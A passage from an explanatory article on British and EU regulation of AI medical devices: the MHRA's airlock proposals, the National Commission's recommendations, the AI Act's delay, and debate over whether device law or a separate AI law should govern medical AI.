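British regulators have used the word "airlock" for two different things. One is the airlock classification rule, a proposal in the 2021 consultation for products whose risk is unclear. The MHRA would have let patients use such a product under a temporary classification, while restricting and monitoring it as if it were high-risk until regulators fully understood the risks. The government put the idea on hold in 2022, intending to consult on it again.

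Gilbert and colleagues explain that the rule is meant to combine early access with extra safety measures, but they don't clearly endorse it. The rule's main weakness is that patients would use the product before anyone knew how dangerous it was. It might also undermine early access, because a start-up that had to meet the requirements of the highest risk class from the first day might decide to wait or to launch elsewhere.

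The AI Airlock, which the MHRA set up later, is a regulatory sandbox in which the regulator works with selected developers on real products to find out how it should test and monitor them. It uses the results in its guidance. After a pilot and a second phase, the programme secured three more years of government funding, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Applications for the third phase opened on 6 October 2026, and the MHRA planned to choose the first developers in November. This phase concentrates on monitoring devices already in use, where change control plans are weakest. Like Pre-Cert, the Airlock may include too few products to represent every kind of medical AI.

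### After British approval

Approval lets a company sell a device in Britain, but the health service still has to decide whether the device is worth buying. NICE advises on that decision, and Gilbert and colleagues praise the government for starting to bring approval and NICE's evaluation together. The proposed device rules shared principles with NICE's evidence standards for digital health technologies, which include ways of measuring how a product's performance changes over time. Ideally, the maker of a skin app could collect one set of data on missed melanomas and use it for both approval and NICE's evaluation.

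Pear Therapeutics, one of the nine Pre-Cert companies, illustrates the need for this. It had FDA authorisation for apps to treat addiction and insomnia but struggled to get insurers to pay for them. It filed for bankruptcy on 7 April 2023, a week before the paper came out.

British approval may also be of limited use abroad. Gilbert and colleagues warn that developers could face "surprisingly large hurdles" when they try to use it to get approval in another market, such as a CE mark for the EU. Britain's rules are likely to differ more from other countries' rules as they become better suited to new kinds of software.

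The MHRA's recent plans would mostly help foreign companies sell in Britain. Its strategy for 2030 would expand the routes by which Britain relies on or recognises the decisions of foreign regulators, including the FDA, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). This should help American companies, but it gives British companies no easier route into Germany. Cooperation on the rules themselves might eventually help exporters more. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

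### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

The National Commission published its report on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year. It concluded that regulation should be more proportionate, follow a product throughout its working life and involve the whole health system.

Much of this resembles what Gilbert and colleagues had recommended or praised. The Commission wants makers to be able to get changes authorised in advance, and wants sandboxes used more. It also recommends surveillance in proportion to a device's risks, benefits and uncertainties, according to *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026). The Commission need not have taken these ideas from the paper, since the FDA and the British government had already proposed several of them. The field is also small, and Alastair Denniston, who chaired the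 Commission, co-wrote the 2022 article on NICE's evidence standards that Gilbert and colleagues cite.

The proposal for staged authorisation comes closest to the old airlock rule. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Health services would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits, and its maker would get fuller authorisation only after the model proved safe and effective in practice. Unlike the airlock rule, which dealt with how to classify a product of uncertain risk, this proposal also deals with where the product may be used. HTN mentions partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

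This could move the bottleneck to hospitals. In Europe, manufacturers waited for notified bodies. Under staged authorisation, they might wait for hospitals with enough trained staff and good enough data systems to supervise a new model. Jennifer Dixon, a member of the Commission, called the health service's capacity to implement and monitor AI "the real test". She is chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission.

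Other recommendations would make the system stricter. The Commission wants fines for manufacturers who break the rules, and a way for the public to look up safety information about a device, including adverse incidents. It also recommends a way to identify which version of an AI device is in use, because investigators could otherwise struggle to connect a missed melanoma with a particular retraining. Research that the MHRA published earlier in 2026 showed support for stricter rules, as 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought its requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

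On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, but its commitments were limited. It promised only to explore staged authorisation. It will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, and it intends to publish a timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring of that year.

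## Its case against a separate AI law, and how the paper was received

Britain planned to regulate medical AI under its device rules, mostly through guidance, while the EU was preparing a general law, the AI Act, that would cover medical devices as well as software for uses such as recruitment and migration control. Gilbert and colleagues agreed that Europe regulated medical AI too loosely. The MDR had changed the risk classes for software, but neither its text nor the official guidance defined an AI-enabled device. However, they doubted that the AI Act would solve the problem.

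One reason against a separate AI law is legal. In a 2022 analysis for the Dutch government, Choi, van Eck and colleagues concluded that AI devices needed better regulation, but that the draft AI Act was not the best way to provide it and clashed with many parts of the MDR. The other reason is the shortage of assessors under the MDR. A body that checks a device under both laws needs staff who understand machine learning as well as medicine, and notified bodies had warned that the AI Act could bring the shortage back. Their warning deserves some weight because they would have earned more fees from the extra checks.

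### Three alternatives to a new law

Gilbert and colleagues name three other ways to close the gaps. The EU could amend the MDR, perhaps at the review due by 2027. The European Commission could adopt common specifications, binding technical rules for device categories that lack detailed harmonised standards. Or officials could publish guidance on how the existing MDR applies to AI.

Developers might, for example, train a skin app mostly on light skin. An amended MDR could require, in general terms, that training data represent the people who will use the device. A common specification could set a minimum number of melanomas on dark skin for the test set, and a manufacturer could depart from it only by showing that its own solution was at least as safe. Guidance could include the same number, but only as a recommendation.

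Gilbert et al. prefer guidance, which they consider "better suited for the current stage of development" of an industry that ranges from start-ups to large companies, but they don't argue the point at length. Presumably they mean that officials can revise guidance as testing methods improve, while an error in a binding text remains until legislators amend it.

Guidance has the obvious weakness that it isn't binding. If a manufacturer skips the test on dark skin, its notified body can refuse a certificate only by finding a breach of the MDR itself, which requires the device to be safe and to perform as intended. Notified bodies might disagree about whether the missing data amounts to a breach, and since manufacturers choose their notified body, a company could look for a lenient one. In practice, notified bodies probably treat official guidance as nearly compulsory, which reduces this problem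 but also removes some of the flexibility that made guidance attractive.

### An expert panel, and the trouble with sandboxes

Gilbert and colleagues add that either specifications or guidance would need supporting research, which the EU has no one to coordinate. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a broad research remit for medicines but a very limited role in devices. As a partial solution, they propose an expert panel on AI. The MDR already requires the Commission to designate expert panels, organised by medical discipline, that give opinions on the clinical evidence for higher-risk devices and advise the Commission. The new panel would cover AI and digital health and serve as a centre of expertise for regulators, companies and everyone else involved.

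A panel on AI would fill a gap. Dermatologists know how a missed melanoma harms a patient, but they may not notice that all the test photographs came from one brand of phone. AI specialists on a panel could notice this and give every notified body the same answer. But the panels review evidence only for higher-risk devices, so a class IIa skin app would not normally reach one. The new panel would have to work mostly through general advice, which would not be binding either.

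The Commission's reform proposal of December 2025 addresses the same gap differently. According to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*, it would give the EMA a stronger role in coordinating device regulation and offer companies more scientific, technical and regulatory expertise. An agency with permanent staff could probably do more than a panel of outside experts.

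Gilbert et al. also think that Europe's dispersed system is badly placed to experiment. A regulatory sandbox is useful only if somebody can change policy based on the results. Notified bodies don't make policy, and investigating future policy isn't their job. If one of them ran a sandbox and found that a quarterly test on new photographs caught faults better than a full reassessment, it couldn't turn that finding into a rule that the dozens of other notified bodies had to follow.

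Here the AI Act somewhat weakens the case against it, because it gives the job to public authorities. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, every member state has to set up at least one sandbox in which companies try out AI together with the supervisory authority. The deadline has moved to 2 August 2027, so the sandboxes are mostly still to come, but guidance under the MDR could not have committed member states to setting them up.

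### Whether the companion article disagrees

In the companion article, published later in 2023, Li and colleagues call the MDR "insufficient for regulating the unique characteristics of AIeMD". They object that it neglects harms across a population and names the manufacturer as the main party responsible. With an AI device, one organisation may supply the data, another may train the model, and a hospital may run it on patients quite unlike those in the data. They also point out that the MDR requires only that a device be safe and perform as intended, so a manufacturer doesn't have to explain to users how the software reached its answer.

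The AI Act deals with these matters directly. As Li and colleagues describe the draft, a maker of high-risk AI would have to examine its data for possible bias and gaps, keep traceable records, tell users enough to interpret the output, and provide for human oversight. The draft also separated the duties of the company that develops a system from those of the organisation that uses it. The maker of the skin app would have to check whether its photographs represented dark skin, even if its notified body did not raise the issue. The draft even allowed for changes planned in advance, a version of the change control plans that Gilbert and colleagues admire in America and Britain.

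The viewpoint and its companion article agree that medical AI needs better regulation but disagree on how to achieve it. The viewpoint argues that the gaps "are not best addressed through new legislation", while the companion article argues that devices which keep learning after approval would need "a new regulatory regime". The companion article also expects the AI Act and the MDR to be "complementary and mutually supportive", whereas the viewpoint relies on a legal analysis that found them incompatible in many respects.

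This is not quite a contradiction, because a new regime need not mean a new statute. Li and colleagues say, when discussing Britain, that statutes may be a poor way to regulate products that change faster than parliaments legislate. They also share the worry about overlap. In 2023 they could not tell whether a manufacturer would have to meet overlapping duties once or twice, or whether the same notified bodies would check both sets. One can believe both that the MDR has serious gaps and that the AI Act fills them clumsily.

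The companion article also helps show where guidance is the right tool. Li and colleagues find no objective benchmark for how explainable an AI system has to be, and that a model people can interpret in one setting may become uninterpretable in another. A binding rule on explainability could easily have been premature. Testing on dark skin is different, because anyone with the right photographs can count the melanomas an app misses, and a common specification could have required it. Gilbert and colleagues' preference for guidance seems too general, since guidance suits unsettled questions much better than settled ones.

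### The AI Act and its delay

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August, though most duties were to start later. Under the act, an AI device is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an outside check. That covers the vast majority of AI devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, although some class I products that makers certify themselves may not be high-risk. (IVDs are in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.) SkinVision's move from class I to class IIa, for example, would bring it under the high-risk rules, which were due to apply to devices from 2 August 2027.

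Before that date, the Commission proposed amending the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards and other tools that companies need to comply. Gilbert and colleagues had made a similar recommendation for the MDR, whose IT systems they wanted to keep optional until the systems worked. But the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced the mechanism with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the standards may not be finished by then.

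The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices and other regulated products by one year, to 2 August 2028. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. They were the first formal changes to the AI Act since its adoption, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

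Taylor Wessing reads the delay as an admission that harmonised standards, guidance and the infrastructure for conformity assessment were not yet in place. Gilbert and colleagues had feared this kind of unreadiness. They also predicted that the act would create another queue for assessors, but this is untested because the rules do not yet apply to any device.

A high-risk system that is on sale before the rules for such systems start has to meet them only if its maker later changes the design substantially, and COBALT points out that the amending law doesn't clarify what counts as substantial. A company that launches a skin app before August 2028 could stay outside the high-risk rules by leaving the design alone. If its lawyers think retraining might count as substantial, the company has the same perverse incentive as under the MDR to leave a fault in place.

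### One route or two

The bigger dispute in 2026 was over whether the AI Act's high-risk rules should apply directly to medical devices. Annex I of the act lists EU product laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A, which includes the MDR, have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by Section B, the requirements take effect mainly through the sector's own law.

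The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the device reform of 16 December, would amend that list. Device law would become the main framework, the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent, and notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary conformity assessment. The European Parliament wanted a similar change in the Digital Omnibus, as set out in its negotiating position of 26 March, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Both plans resemble Gilbert and colleagues' preference for working through the MDR, but they use legislation rather than the guidance Gilbert and colleagues favoured.

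MedTech Europe, whose member companies would have to comply with both laws, supported the single route. Olbrechts (2026) made its case in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. A company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor its product under device law. In the association's view, a separate procedure for the AI would duplicate that work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check". The requirements on data, transparency and human oversight would still apply under the single route, but the specialists who assess the rest of the device would check them.

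By contrast, Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that under the same amendment AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Patients would lose little if the EU wrote AI requirements into the MDR at the same time as it moved devices to Section B. But if it moved them first and left the details to later acts and standards, there could be some years in which neither law clearly required manufacturers to check their training data. Olbrechts acknowledges this risk and wants the Commission to quickly set out specific requirements in the MDR, with clear dates. Olbrechts also concedes that not all notified bodies are competent to assess AI, so Europe would need more assessors even if a single route spared manufacturers some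 paperwork.

The May deal kept devices in Section A but gave the industry two concessions, according to Taylor Wessing. The Commission can waive particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones, and AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer makes a device high-risk unless the AI's failure would endanger health. A chatbot in the skin app that answers questions about subscriptions would probably qualify for the second concession. Until the Commission uses its new power, device makers have to prepare for both the AI Act and device law.

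Even this didn't settle the matter, because the device reform is a separate bill that still contains the change to Annex I. MedTech Europe (2026) supports the reform's general direction, including certificates without an expiry date and simpler control of changes, but asks for amendments.

The main warnings about patient safety have come from the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. Several of those companies run notified bodies, so they earn money from the checks that the association defends. In July 2026 the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* accused the Commission of abandoning the precautionary principle by largely abolishing unannounced audits and reducing other controls. In September its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act under cover of the device reform. Despite its interest, the association has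 a point about the audits, because an unannounced visit is one of the few checks that might catch a deception like PIP's.

On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the device reform, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. The committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband repeated that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the exemption survived the committee.

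By 5 December the full Parliament had not yet voted. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had announced a vote for December, possibly the committee's. The law can't change until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text. Meanwhile, the maker of a skin app has to prepare for 2028 high-risk rules that may no longer apply to it directly by then. Gilbert and colleagues worried about how new legislation would affect small companies, which probably find this uncertainty harder to handle than a large manufacturer with its own regulatory department does.

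### Citations and later work

In May 2026, about three years after Gilbert and colleagues' article was published, the journal's page for it listed 20 articles and three books that cite it. Eleven of the articles are entirely by other people. The other nine share at least one author with the paper, and Gilbert is an author of seven of them and of one of the books.

The eleven citing papers come mostly from digital health research rather than law. Verbeke and colleagues (2023) interviewed researchers and developers about the governance of studies in consumer mental health apps. Bente and colleagues (2024) reviewed the introduction of eHealth in Europe, including its legal aspects. Kleine and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI tools that support clinical decisions in mental healthcare, and Gehder and Goeldner (2025) studied Germany's route to market for digital health applications. Others deal with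 endoscopy, start-ups and lung disease monitoring. One is a bibliometric overview of the journal itself, where a citation is weak evidence of influence. None has the MDR or the AI Act in its title.

The list also omits the companion article, in which Li and colleagues cite the viewpoint at least four times. They cite it on Britain's legal uncertainty after Brexit, on monitoring a device's performance against preset limits, on the FDA's enforcement discretion, and on the dominance of large companies in the Pre-Cert pilot. None of these citations concerns the recommendation against a new law.

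Some of the authors developed the paper's themes in later work. Later in 2023, Gilbert, Melvin and three others published *Continuous Improvement of Digital Health Applications Linked to Real-World Performance Monitoring*. Its title links frequent updates with monitoring in use, as the viewpoint does when it discusses change control plans. Mathias and colleagues (2024), again including Gilbert, extended the demand for flexibility from regulation to reimbursement in *Digital health technologies need regulation and reimbursement that enable flexible interactions and groupings*. When the AI Act passed, Gilbert responded with *The EU passes the AI Act and its implications for digital medicine are unclear* (2024).

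Williams and Anderson shifted their research towards hospitals. They published *Domesticating AI in medical diagnosis* with four colleagues in 2024, and Williams also worked with Farič and colleagues on a qualitative study of radiology departments starting to use an AI diagnostic system.
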